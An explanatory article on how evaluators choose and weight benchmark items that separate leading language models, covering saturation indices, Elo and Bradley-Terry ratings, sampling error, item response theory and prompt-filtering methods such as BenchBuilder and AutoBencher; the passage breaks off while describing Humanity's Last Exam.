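# Choosing benchmark tasks that separate leading language models, and the risks of rating schemes that reward separation

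## What it means for a task to separate models, and why evaluators want it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and do similar work. Researchers, developers and buyers compare these models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. On many well-known benchmarks the leading models now score almost the same, so evaluators look for questions on which the scores still differ. Some rating schemes automatically give such questions more weight. That can change which model ranks first and what developers work on next, and it can make a benchmark less representative of the work that people actually give to models.

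A benchmark usually covers several tasks, which are kinds of work such as coding or summarising. Each task contains many items, which are single questions or prompts, and a model's score on the task is usually the percentage of items it gets right. A ranking only puts models in order, while a rating gives each model a number and so also shows how far apart they are. A rating scheme is the rule that turns results on many tasks into one number per model. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review that compares AI benchmarks with psychological tests, this rule is often a plain average of accuracy across tasks.

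A task separates two models when their scores on it differ by more than chance would explain (the next section covers the statistical tests). Whether a task does this depends on which models are compared. For example, a spelling test that separates seven-year-olds well will not separate their teachers, who would nearly all get full marks.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Some ratings come from direct contests between models. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Elo system, which comes from chess, converts such results into ratings. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A model rated 1200 should beat a model rated 1100 about 64% of the time, which is the worked example in *GenAI Arena* (2024). After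 each contest the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected, up to a constant, K. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models by clinicians, sets K at 4. With that setting, the 1200 model gains about 1.4 points if it beats the 1100 model and loses about 2.6 if it doesn't.

Elo goes through the contests one at a time, so their order matters and recent ones count for more. This suits a chess player whose strength changes. But most language models stay the same after release, and the website has the full record of votes, so it has no need to update ratings step by step. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that launched the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model for these reasons. Bradley-Terry uses the same formula as Elo for the chance of a win, but it fits all the ratings at once by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most likely.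 Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still uses this method. The method requires that the contests be a fair sample and that every model be linked to every other through some chain of contests, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out.

Ratings of this sort can fail to separate models too. In the sample output that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code, two OpenAI models, o3 and a version of GPT-4o, have ratings of 1079 and 1078, each give or take about 7 points. Those votes give no grounds for preferring either model. The ratings are also purely relative. Adding 100 to every rating would leave all the predicted chances the same, so a buyer can't tell from a rating of 1079 whether the model does good work.

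### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top five models have statistically similar scores close to the maximum, and stagnated when those scores are similar but well below the maximum. To measure similarity, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of a difference between two scores, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The published values of their index follow the formula exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. The index is 1 when the five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high.

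On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The study puts the standard error at 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%, which makes it a case of stagnation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, 11.4 points still separated first place from fifth, and the index was 0.22.

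These values depend heavily on the estimate of noise. For two models at 98.2% and 99.2% on 500 independent items, sampling error alone is about 0.7 points. Using that figure instead of 3.4 would lower the index for MATH-500 to roughly 0.14. The top five models would still be hard to tell apart, because a gap of 1.4 standard errors fails an ordinary significance test, but the label "very high" would no longer apply.

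Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from this count. Because the count uses only the index, it also includes stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore interpret the result as compression among a particular set of models at a particular time, with no fixed score at which a benchmark becomes saturated.

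Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects, and benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated. Expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than others of comparable age. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster because their questions leak into training data. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

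*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) uses a different threshold. It tested 41 freely downloadable models on recognising what a user wants from a short request, and it treats a dataset as saturated once more than half of the models exceed 80% accuracy. On SNIPS, a smart-home dataset with seven possible answers, 32 of the 41 did, including BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% there but did very badly on the other datasets. The 80% rule works well for finding tests that are too easy for the field as a whole, but it is a poor way to judge whether a test separates the strongest models, since thirty models could all exceed 80% and still be well spread out between 80% and 100%.

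Developers react to saturation by changing what they report. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The Indian models in the comparison did best on those two benchmarks. A test that no longer separates the leading models may still be the most useful one for comparing other models with them, but only while developers report the leaders' scores. The study rightly adds that a developer may leave a score out because of cost or marketing.

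Evaluators also want separation for safety reasons. Developers and governments use evaluations to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards, for instance because of their abilities in cybersecurity or biochemistry. If the last three models got nearly everything right, a near-perfect score for the next one cannot show whether it is slightly or far more capable.

Harder items are the usual remedy, but they take time and money to write and check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead uses transcripts, the full records of how a model reached its answer, to tell models apart. The researchers took items that the three strongest earlier models had all solved, kept only correct transcripts, and had a language model compare them in pairs. They used these comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder items. The squared error was about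 a fifth of that from assuming every new model equals the average of the earlier ones, which shows that models with identical scores can differ in ways a judge can see.

The method is not yet reliable. When the tests also covered earlier periods, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of ten cases in mathematics and science. It also underestimated the jump in early 2025 from the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and a safety evaluator would most want to catch that kind of jump.

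### Which model is better, and whether a model is good enough

People who give a test may want to know which candidate is better or whether a candidate is good enough for some purpose. The psychologist Robert Glaser named the two approaches in 1963. Norm-referenced measurement compares a test taker with other test takers, while criterion-referenced measurement compares the test taker with a description of what they should be able to do. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) quotes him as saying that the first depends on "a relative standard" and the second on "an absolute standard of quality".

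The education researcher James Popham explains the difference between criterion-referenced and norm-referenced measurement with a spelling test in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). The test samples a list of 250 difficult words, and a pupil spells 90% of them correctly. The criterion-referenced reading is that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list. The norm-referenced reading depends on how other pupils did, so the same score might put the pupil at the 78th percentile, the 98th or the 30th. Popham insists that the two terms describe ways of reading a score, and that the same test can support both.

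Separation is useful for norm-referenced decisions. If nearly every pupil gets nearly every word right on a spelling test, the teacher can no longer rank them but still knows that they can spell. Someone choosing the best students for a few places in an advanced mathematics class does need a ranking, because "best" is a relative term, as Popham (2011) notes in *Popham on the Types of Test*. A teacher might build a test specifically to spread those students out. For a criterion-referenced decision, the test only has to distinguish those who meet the criterion from those who don't, so spread among people who have all passed is of no use.

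The same holds for saturation in AI. If a benchmark is a sound test of a skill and every leading model scores near the top, that may simply be good news about how well models perform that skill, as Akhtar and colleagues say. If the skill is sorting mail, for example, a company that needs it can choose among those models on price.

Most AI benchmarking is norm-referenced, meaning that it scores models relative to one another. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that the field should move towards fixed standards, mainly because norms need a stable population. AI models don't form one, since few exist at each scale and new ones keep changing the frontier. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes the same criticism and instead uses scales that grade each item by the kinds of thinking it demands. Fixed standards are harder to build, however, because evaluators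 must understand an ability well enough to describe it, whereas a ranking needs only a set of models and some items on which they differ. I expect this convenience explains much of the appeal of separation.

### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, two models, A and B, take a benchmark with four tasks. The second column shows each task's share of people's actual use.

| Task | Share of use | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
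|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email | 60% | 96 | 94 | +2 |
| Coding | 25% | 80 | 74 | +6 |
| Long documents | 10% | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| Logic puzzles | 5% | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| **Use-weighted average** | | **84.6** | **83.6** | **+1** |
| **Plain average** | | **64** | **70** | **−6** |

A use-weighted average weights each task by its share of use. By this measure, A scores 0.60 × 96 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 84.6, one point ahead of B's 83.6. The plain average weights the four tasks equally and puts B ahead by six points, 70 to 64.

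Nearly all of the reversal comes from the logic puzzles, which separate the models far more than any other task, though almost nobody uses the models for them. B's 30-point lead on puzzles contributes 1.5 points in the use-weighted average, where A's leads on email and coding outweigh it, and 7.5 points in the plain average. If the other three tasks keep their relative weights, B overtakes A once the puzzles make up a little over 8% of the total.

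The plain average gives a task that makes up 5% of use the same weight as one that makes up 60%, so equal weighting is also a choice, not a neutral default. The list of tasks is a choice too. Splitting email into two tasks, business and private, would raise its weight in the plain average from a quarter to two fifths without any change in the models.

Neither average shows whether a model is good enough for a particular use. A user who needs at least 90 on email can use either model. One who needs at least 75 on coding has to use A, and one who needs at least 40 on logic puzzles has to use B.

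Real benchmarks are also sensitive to such choices. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) averaged the scores of some 55 models over every possible selection of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. The 70 selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. The models were older and more closely related than today's commercial models, so the exact counts may not carry over. Dehghani and colleagues also object to averaging itself, because one bad result can pull down the average of a model that excels at the one task a user needs.

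## How separation is measured

### Spread

The simplest measure of separation is the spread of the scores. For two models, this is the gap between their scores, such as the 30 points on the logic puzzles in the invented example. For more models, evaluators can use the range, which is the best score minus the worst, or the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the mean. Both need only one score per model. *AutoBencher* (2024), which describes a system for building benchmarks automatically, uses a measure of this kind, based on models' accuracies on one dataset. *The Measure of All Measures* proposes separability, hardness and diversity as measures of benchmark quality.

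Spread depends heavily on which models are in the comparison. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. With four deliberately weak models in the pool, the standard deviation of the scores was about 21 points. Among the strong models alone it was about 3 points, which is the figure someone choosing between leading models needs.

Chance also produces spread. If five models all have a true pass rate of 50% and each answers its own random set of 100 items, their best and worst scores will differ by about 12 points on average. With 10,000 items each, the average difference falls to about 1.2 points. Spread alone would therefore make the short test look ten times better at separating the models, even though they are equal.

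### Sampling error and the number of items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). If two models score p_A and p_B on separate samples of n items, the standard error of the difference is √((p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B))/n). A difference is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 times this standard error, which happens about one time in twenty when the models are equally accurate.

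Solving for n gives the number of items at which an observed gap reaches that threshold:

n = 1.96² × (p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

The email task in the invented example, where the models score 96% and 94%, needs 3.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004, or about 910 items. For the logic puzzles, where they score 50% and 20%, 100 items are plenty because the 30-point gap is 4.7 times its standard error of 6.4 points.

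An evaluator who cares about email can therefore write a longer email test instead of turning to harder tasks such as puzzles. The figure of 910 is a minimum, though, because if the true gap is two points, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about 1,860 items.

At some point, adding more items is no longer worthwhile. *MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) compared 93 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on 22 Portuguese tasks. A typical pair among the top six differed by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while results on individual tasks varied by about 0.05. By the same kind of calculation, separating such a pair would take about 380 tasks. Stekel recommends using harder or more discriminating tasks instead, but warns that so small a gap may be noise. Few users would notice the gap even if it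 is real.

Evaluators can often use fewer items if they give both models the same ones. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so comparing results item by item cancels out part of the luck in the choice of questions. If the two models' results on the email items had a correlation of 0.5, about 460 items would be enough instead of 910. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found savings of roughly this size across many benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be told apart if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and by about 8 if the evaluator uses it.

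A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so running each item several times and averaging the results reduces another part of the noise. In Wang's example, pairing and averaging together lower the necessary gap on HumanEval to between 2 and 4 points. But repeated runs can't reduce the noise that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. In one of Miller's examples, where pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second run cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

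All these formulas assume that items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Separability with confidence

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced separability with confidence together with the benchmark Arena-Hard. Separability with confidence is the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so it reflects both spread and sampling error in one number for a whole benchmark.

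Li and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of results at random from the recorded ones, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and then recalculated every model's score. They did this 100 times. Each model's interval spans the middle 95% of its recalculated scores.

This measure can reveal a weakness that rank correlation misses. MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, ranked 20 leading models in nearly the same order as human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.90. But its confidence intervals were so wide that it clearly separated only 43 of the 190 pairs of models (22.6%).

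The overlap rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, whereas a test of the difference requires only 2.77. For the email task, the rule would raise the number of items needed from 910 to about 1,800. The rule also loses the gain from pairing, because it gives each model its own interval. Wang points out that no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison, because the difference between two similar models is much less noisy than the difference between either of them and a third.

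A high percentage may also come mainly from easy comparisons. Stekel's benchmark separated 78.7% of all 4,278 pairs of models but only about 3% of the pairs next to each other in the ranking. Stekel resampled tasks and compared the models directly, without using the overlap rule. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed another public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 190 tests at the 95% level would produce nine or ten false differences even if all 20 models were equal.

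A benchmark can separate two models with high confidence but rank them in the wrong order. Li and colleagues therefore use a second measure that compares the benchmark's rankings with human preferences. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and human preferences separate them in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them.

### Item-total correlation

The measures so far describe a whole task or benchmark. To find out which items separate the models, evaluators can compute each item's item-total correlation, which is the correlation between the models' results on that item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and their total scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that models that get the item right tend to do well overall.

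When an item is correlated with the total score, the total should leave out that item. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) does this to avoid what psychometricians call part-whole inflation, where an item's correlation is higher because the item is part of the total. On a test of 25 equally variable, unrelated items, for example, each item would have a correlation of 0.2 with a total that included it. Every item would then be right at the cut-off that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses for the corrected correlation when choosing items to estimate models' abilities.

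*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the corrected measure to 567 MMLU items and 66 models. One item had a correlation of 0.84, and the models' pass rate on it rose steadily with their score on the rest of the test. Two other items had correlations near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

A low correlation doesn't prove that an item is bad. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the correlation must be positive if a single ability determines all the results in the way the simplest item model assumes. If a benchmark needs several abilities, a sound item can have a low or negative correlation because it tests a skill that few other items share. An evaluator who drops such items makes the benchmark more uniform and may stop testing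 a skill that users need.

An item's correlation with total score also tends to be lower if the item is very easy or very hard. If total scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is about 0.80 for an item that half the models pass, but about 0.47 for one that 95% pass. If every model gives the same answer, the correlation is undefined. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because all the generative models had answered alike. Most of these were items that every model got right.

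### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the abilities of the models and the properties of the items together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the item in the place of the opposing model. Evaluators start from a table of right and wrong answers, and a program searches for the values that make those answers most likely. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they usually set the models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

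Discrimination sets how steeply the pass rate rises with ability near the item's difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example item with a discrimination of about 2.45. A model with ability half a unit above the item's difficulty would pass it 77% of the time, and a model half a unit below would pass only 23% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the same two models would pass 56% and 44% of the time.

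Under this formula, items with higher discrimination have more influence on estimated ability, so ability is not just a rescaled percentage score. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) found groups of models that had similar average results on an MMLU subject but different estimated abilities. The difference almost vanished when they weighted each item by its discrimination. An evaluator who reports these abilities is therefore using a rating scheme that rewards separation.

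### Item information

An item's information measures how much one answer to it helps to pin down a model's ability. It follows from the formula in three steps:

1. The slope of the curve is aP(1−P), so a small difference δ in ability changes the pass rate by aP(1−P)δ.
2. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of P(1−P).
3. The square of the change divided by the variance is a²P(1−P)δ², so the information per squared unit of ability is a²P(1−P).

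For a given discrimination, an item provides the most information when P, the probability of a correct answer, is one half. The standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a test with less informative items must be longer to reach the same precision.

| Pass rate | Information, with a = 1 | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|
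| 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 278 |
| 96% | 0.038 | 651 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2,525 |

Separating two models takes more items when the items are easy, and the formula can be used to estimate how many more. If the email items all have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, pass rates of 96% and 94% correspond to abilities 0.43 units apart. On items with a difficulty midway between those abilities, the models would score about 55% and 45%, and about 170 items would separate them instead of 910. This assumes that the harder items test the same ability. If an evaluator makes email items harder by adding logic puzzles, fewer items are needed, but the test is no longer about email.

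High discrimination alone does not make an item informative about the leading models. A model with an ability of 3 passes an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 3 about 99.8% of the time, so the item's information at that ability is only 0.02. If the discrimination is 1 instead, the model passes about 88% of the time and the information is 0.105, nearly five times as much. The item with higher discrimination is better at telling weak models from middling ones, but strong models almost always pass it.

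Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they scored the strong models on two selections of 1,000 items. On the items with the highest discrimination, the variance of the scores was zero to four decimal places. On the items with the most information, the standard deviation was about 5.5 points. The ranking from these items had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. This improvement is large but rests on very few models. The correlations fit a comparison of only seven, in which one of the 21 pairs was out of order with the selected items and eight were out of order with the full set.

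A benchmark can also miss an improvement if its items leave a gap in difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* for a model that improves only within a narrow band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, no statistical test is guaranteed to detect the improvement better than chance, however often the model repeats the benchmark. New items help only if some fall in the gap.

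### Guessing and ceilings

The two-parameter formula assumes that a very weak model gets nothing right and a very strong one gets everything right. The four-parameter version relaxes both assumptions:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the guessing rate, about 0.25 for a question with four options, and d is the ceiling, the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model. A ceiling well below 1 may mean that the item is ambiguous, its answer key is wrong, or it is too hard for even the best models. Land and Bikel note that without d, strong models' failures distort the estimate of the item's difficulty or discrimination.

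The information becomes a²(P−c)²(d−P)² / ((d−c)²P(1−P)). With four options and no ceiling problem, it peaks at a pass rate of about 68% rather than 50%, because some right answers at lower pass rates are lucky guesses. The peak is also 38% lower than for an item that nobody can guess. An evaluator who always aims for a 50% pass rate will therefore choose multiple-choice items that are somewhat too hard.

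### Dependence on the models tested

In practice, an estimate of an item's discrimination depends on which models were tested. Textbooks present it as an advantage of item response theory that an item's properties don't depend on who took the test, and *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) repeats this claim. It holds, up to a change of scale, if the formula is right for every test-taker and the sample covers the relevant abilities. Either condition may fail for language models, which differ in their training and keep getting stronger.

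Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU shows why this matters. It covered 6,544 model entries, nearly all from an archived leaderboard of freely downloadable models. High school government and politics had a mean discrimination of 1.93. High school mathematics had a mean of 0.16, and 121 of its 270 items had a discrimination of zero. The mathematics items were also very hard for these models, so many of them could do little better than guess. The same items might separate a stronger group well, and a still stronger group would get them all right. (The researchers fitted a separate scale for each subject, so the two means are only roughly comparable.)

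Some evidence suggests that the estimates are stable within a single generation of models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also reports estimates for 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from a pool of 122 models. They changed little when the researchers resampled the models or left out one developer at a time. This suggests that small changes to the pool have little effect, but it doesn't show whether the estimates would hold for a much stronger generation of models.

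### Uncertainty in the item estimates

A benchmark may have thousands of items but only a few dozen models from which to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the standard errors of these estimates fall with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving them takes four times as many models. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its results but does not increase the number of distinct models. Closely related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and Land and Bikel kept only models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated below 0.8 with one another.

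*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) estimates the uncertainty in PSN-IRT, Zhou and colleagues' neural-network version of item response theory. The method treats the fitted values as the centre of a bell curve, whose width depends on how quickly the fit worsens away from that centre. Applied to the answers of 12 models to 29,309 items, it separated only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with more than 95% probability.

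That result probably exaggerates how similar the models were. The pool ranged from small, old models to leading ones, and with so many items, the sampling error of a difference in plain accuracy is less than half a percentage point. The models' answers differed clearly, so the wide intervals seem to come mostly from the neural network and the approximation. The finding is a reason to distrust small differences in these ability estimates, but it doesn't show that the models performed equally well on the items.

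The analysis also found that estimates of item information depend heavily on how uncertainty about difficulty is handled. At the ability of the strongest model, 88% of items had almost no information when Mandujano Reyes used the single best estimate of each item's difficulty, compared with 6.5% when averaging over the plausible difficulties. With 100 items or more, averaging was better for choosing a small set that reproduced the full ranking. Neither method reliably beat choosing items at random. Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the target ranking, which came from the same fitted model and can be recovered from almost any reasonable sample of items. Zhou and colleagues had used human votes, which are a harder and more independent test.

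The method still gives no error bar for discrimination. When Mandujano Reyes let difficulty and discrimination vary together, the predicted probabilities no longer matched the results well, so the final version fixes discrimination at its best estimate. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, an estimate that is 40% too high nearly doubles the information an item appears to provide.

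## How prompts and questions are filtered to separate models

Evaluators can use these measures to choose items while building a benchmark. But the measures require results from many models on every candidate item, which is expensive when there are hundreds of thousands of candidates. Some methods therefore use less expensive signs that an item will separate models.

### Scoring prompts before the models answer them

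BenchBuilder, the program with which Li and colleagues made the Arena-Hard benchmark (its full name is Arena-Hard-Auto), works in five steps:

1. It takes 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena and removes duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and prompts in languages other than English.
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm sort similar prompts into about 4,000 topics.
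3. GPT-4 Turbo gives each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. The program drops prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five.
5. From the 500 or so topics that remain, it picks 250 at random and takes two prompts from each, which makes 500.

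A casual greeting gets no points. A question about who was US president in 1975 gets four, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video gets all seven. Scoring all 200,000 prompts costs about $500.

Li and colleagues tested whether higher-scoring prompts separate models better, even though none of the seven qualities is about separation. They took 50 prompts at each score and compared three pairs of models, each with a stronger and a weaker member. The stronger model tended to win more often on prompts with higher scores.

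On separability with confidence, Arena-Hard-Auto clearly separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 leading models in 2024, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench. But most of that difference seems to have little to do with the filter, since Arena-Hard-Auto also has three times as many prompts and scores answers differently. A fairer comparison is with two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena. With a single judgment per prompt, the random sets separated 74.7% and 76.3% of the pairs, while Arena-Hard-Auto separated 80.5%, or 8 to 11 more of the 190 pairs.

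The filter made more difference to whether the models came out in the right order. The filtered set's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes, while the random sets reached only 0.65 and 0.73. (Filtering also helped in a similar test with prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.)

The choice of judge can also change how well a benchmark agrees with human votes while barely changing its separability. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, separability fell only slightly, to 83.7%, but the measure of confident agreement with human votes fell from 90.9% to 66.7%.

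A prompt must have at least six of the seven qualities to be included. A request for a love poem needs little problem-solving or technical accuracy, so it would almost certainly be excluded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical prompts. The second version of the benchmark, released in 2025, has 500 new hard prompts and adds 250 creative-writing prompts.

### Searching for topics that separate models

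*AutoBencher* has a language model write new items and uses a formula to choose among the topics it proposes. The program looks for the topic with the highest value of

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model. Separability is the mean absolute deviation of the models' accuracies, which is their average distance from the mean. The program predicts the models' accuracies on the new dataset from their results on older ones. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies, so it is high when the models rank in an unexpected order.

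The topic must also be salient, meaning important enough to test. For factual subjects, the matching Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views. The researchers judged the salience of mathematics topics themselves.

The weights are β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10. The larger weight on separability is meant to put the three terms on a similar scale, not to favor separability. The history datasets had average values of 0.39 for novelty, 0.44 for difficulty and 0.042 for separability, so after weighting the terms contribute 0.39, 0.44 and 0.42.

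The search runs for eight rounds. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes about 50 questions on each, with help that the models taking the test don't get, such as Wikipedia articles or a Python library that computes the answers. One model then takes the test, and GPT-4 uses its scores to propose harder topics in the next round. Calculating novelty and separability requires results from every model, so the program leaves these two terms until the end, when it computes J for all the topics and writes a larger dataset on the topic with the best J.

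As a result, separability only helps to choose among topics that the program found by searching for difficult ones. Difficult topics often separate models, but not when every model fails them.

The gains in separability were modest. On the history datasets, the models' accuracies lay 4.2 percentage points from their average, compared with 3.1 on the history subjects in MMLU. Separability rose by 1.5 points in economics, 1.1 in science and 0.4 in the multilingual datasets. In mathematics it fell from 17.8 to 12.2 points, although the paper states that the improvements hold in every domain.

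Novelty increased much more, and some of the results were surprising. Google's Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests, came sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, rose from eighth to second. Such results can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge that broad tests miss. *AutoBencher* rewards departures from earlier rankings, whereas Li and colleagues count agreement with an accepted ranking in a benchmark's favour. Neither criterion shows whether a surprising order reflects the models' abilities or a fault in the test.

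### Choosing items that split the models evenly

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) object in *SSP-Bench* that AutoBencher gives every item on a topic the same difficulty score. Their program scores each item separately. It builds tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, avoid false statements and protect personal data.

For most of these tests, a language model writes candidate items from outside sources, such as Wikipedia or a database of AI incidents. Three small models try the items, and their results steer the next round towards items that are neither too easy nor too hard. A larger panel then answers every candidate. The program adds items to the benchmark one at a time, choosing the candidate with the highest weighted sum of difficulty, separability, novelty and diversity, provided it is not too similar to those already chosen.

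Separability has the largest weight, 5.0. For each item it equals p(1−p), where p is the share of models that pass. With ten models, an item that five pass scores 0.25, one that nine pass scores 0.09, and one that all ten pass scores 0.

This looks like the formula for item information with a discrimination of 1, but here p is the share of the panel that passed, not one model's chance of passing. The formula doesn't account for which models passed, so an item that only the five weakest models pass also scores 0.25, even though it would move weaker models up the ranking. Item-total correlation would distinguish this item from one that only the five strongest pass.

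Deniz and colleagues tested the benchmark on models that had played no part in choosing the items, which is a good safeguard. They counted two models as separated if their scores differed by more than one percentage point. On the safety test, the full formula separated 94.2% of pairs, compared with 85.2% for random items from the same pool, but choosing items by difficulty alone separated 93.2%. On the hallucination test, which measures false statements, the full formula and difficulty alone both separated 85.9% of pairs, compared with 82.2% for random items.

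The heavy weight on separability therefore added very little, probably because most candidates were fairly easy. In the hallucination pool, the average difficulty was about 0.26, so choosing harder items also meant moving closer to an even split. In a pool of very hard items, the two criteria would conflict, because harder items would be further from an even split.

Selection also can't create differences that the models don't have. On the hallucination test, every model except the smallest scored between 85.6% and 92.9%, and only 62% of pairs of models were more than three points apart.

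On the safety test, the best and worst models were 47.7 points apart, versus 14.1 on the existing leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues used for comparison. Yet the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders) of −0.02. The researchers traced this to the existing leaderboard, which averaged tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with tests of whether its output contains harmful language. When they used only the refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67. They could not have told from the wider gap alone which ranking to trust, so they had to examine what each test measured.

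### Admitting only questions that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) filtered questions very strictly, and by difficulty alone. It asked experts around the world to write questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. Before an expert could submit a question, the system tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images.

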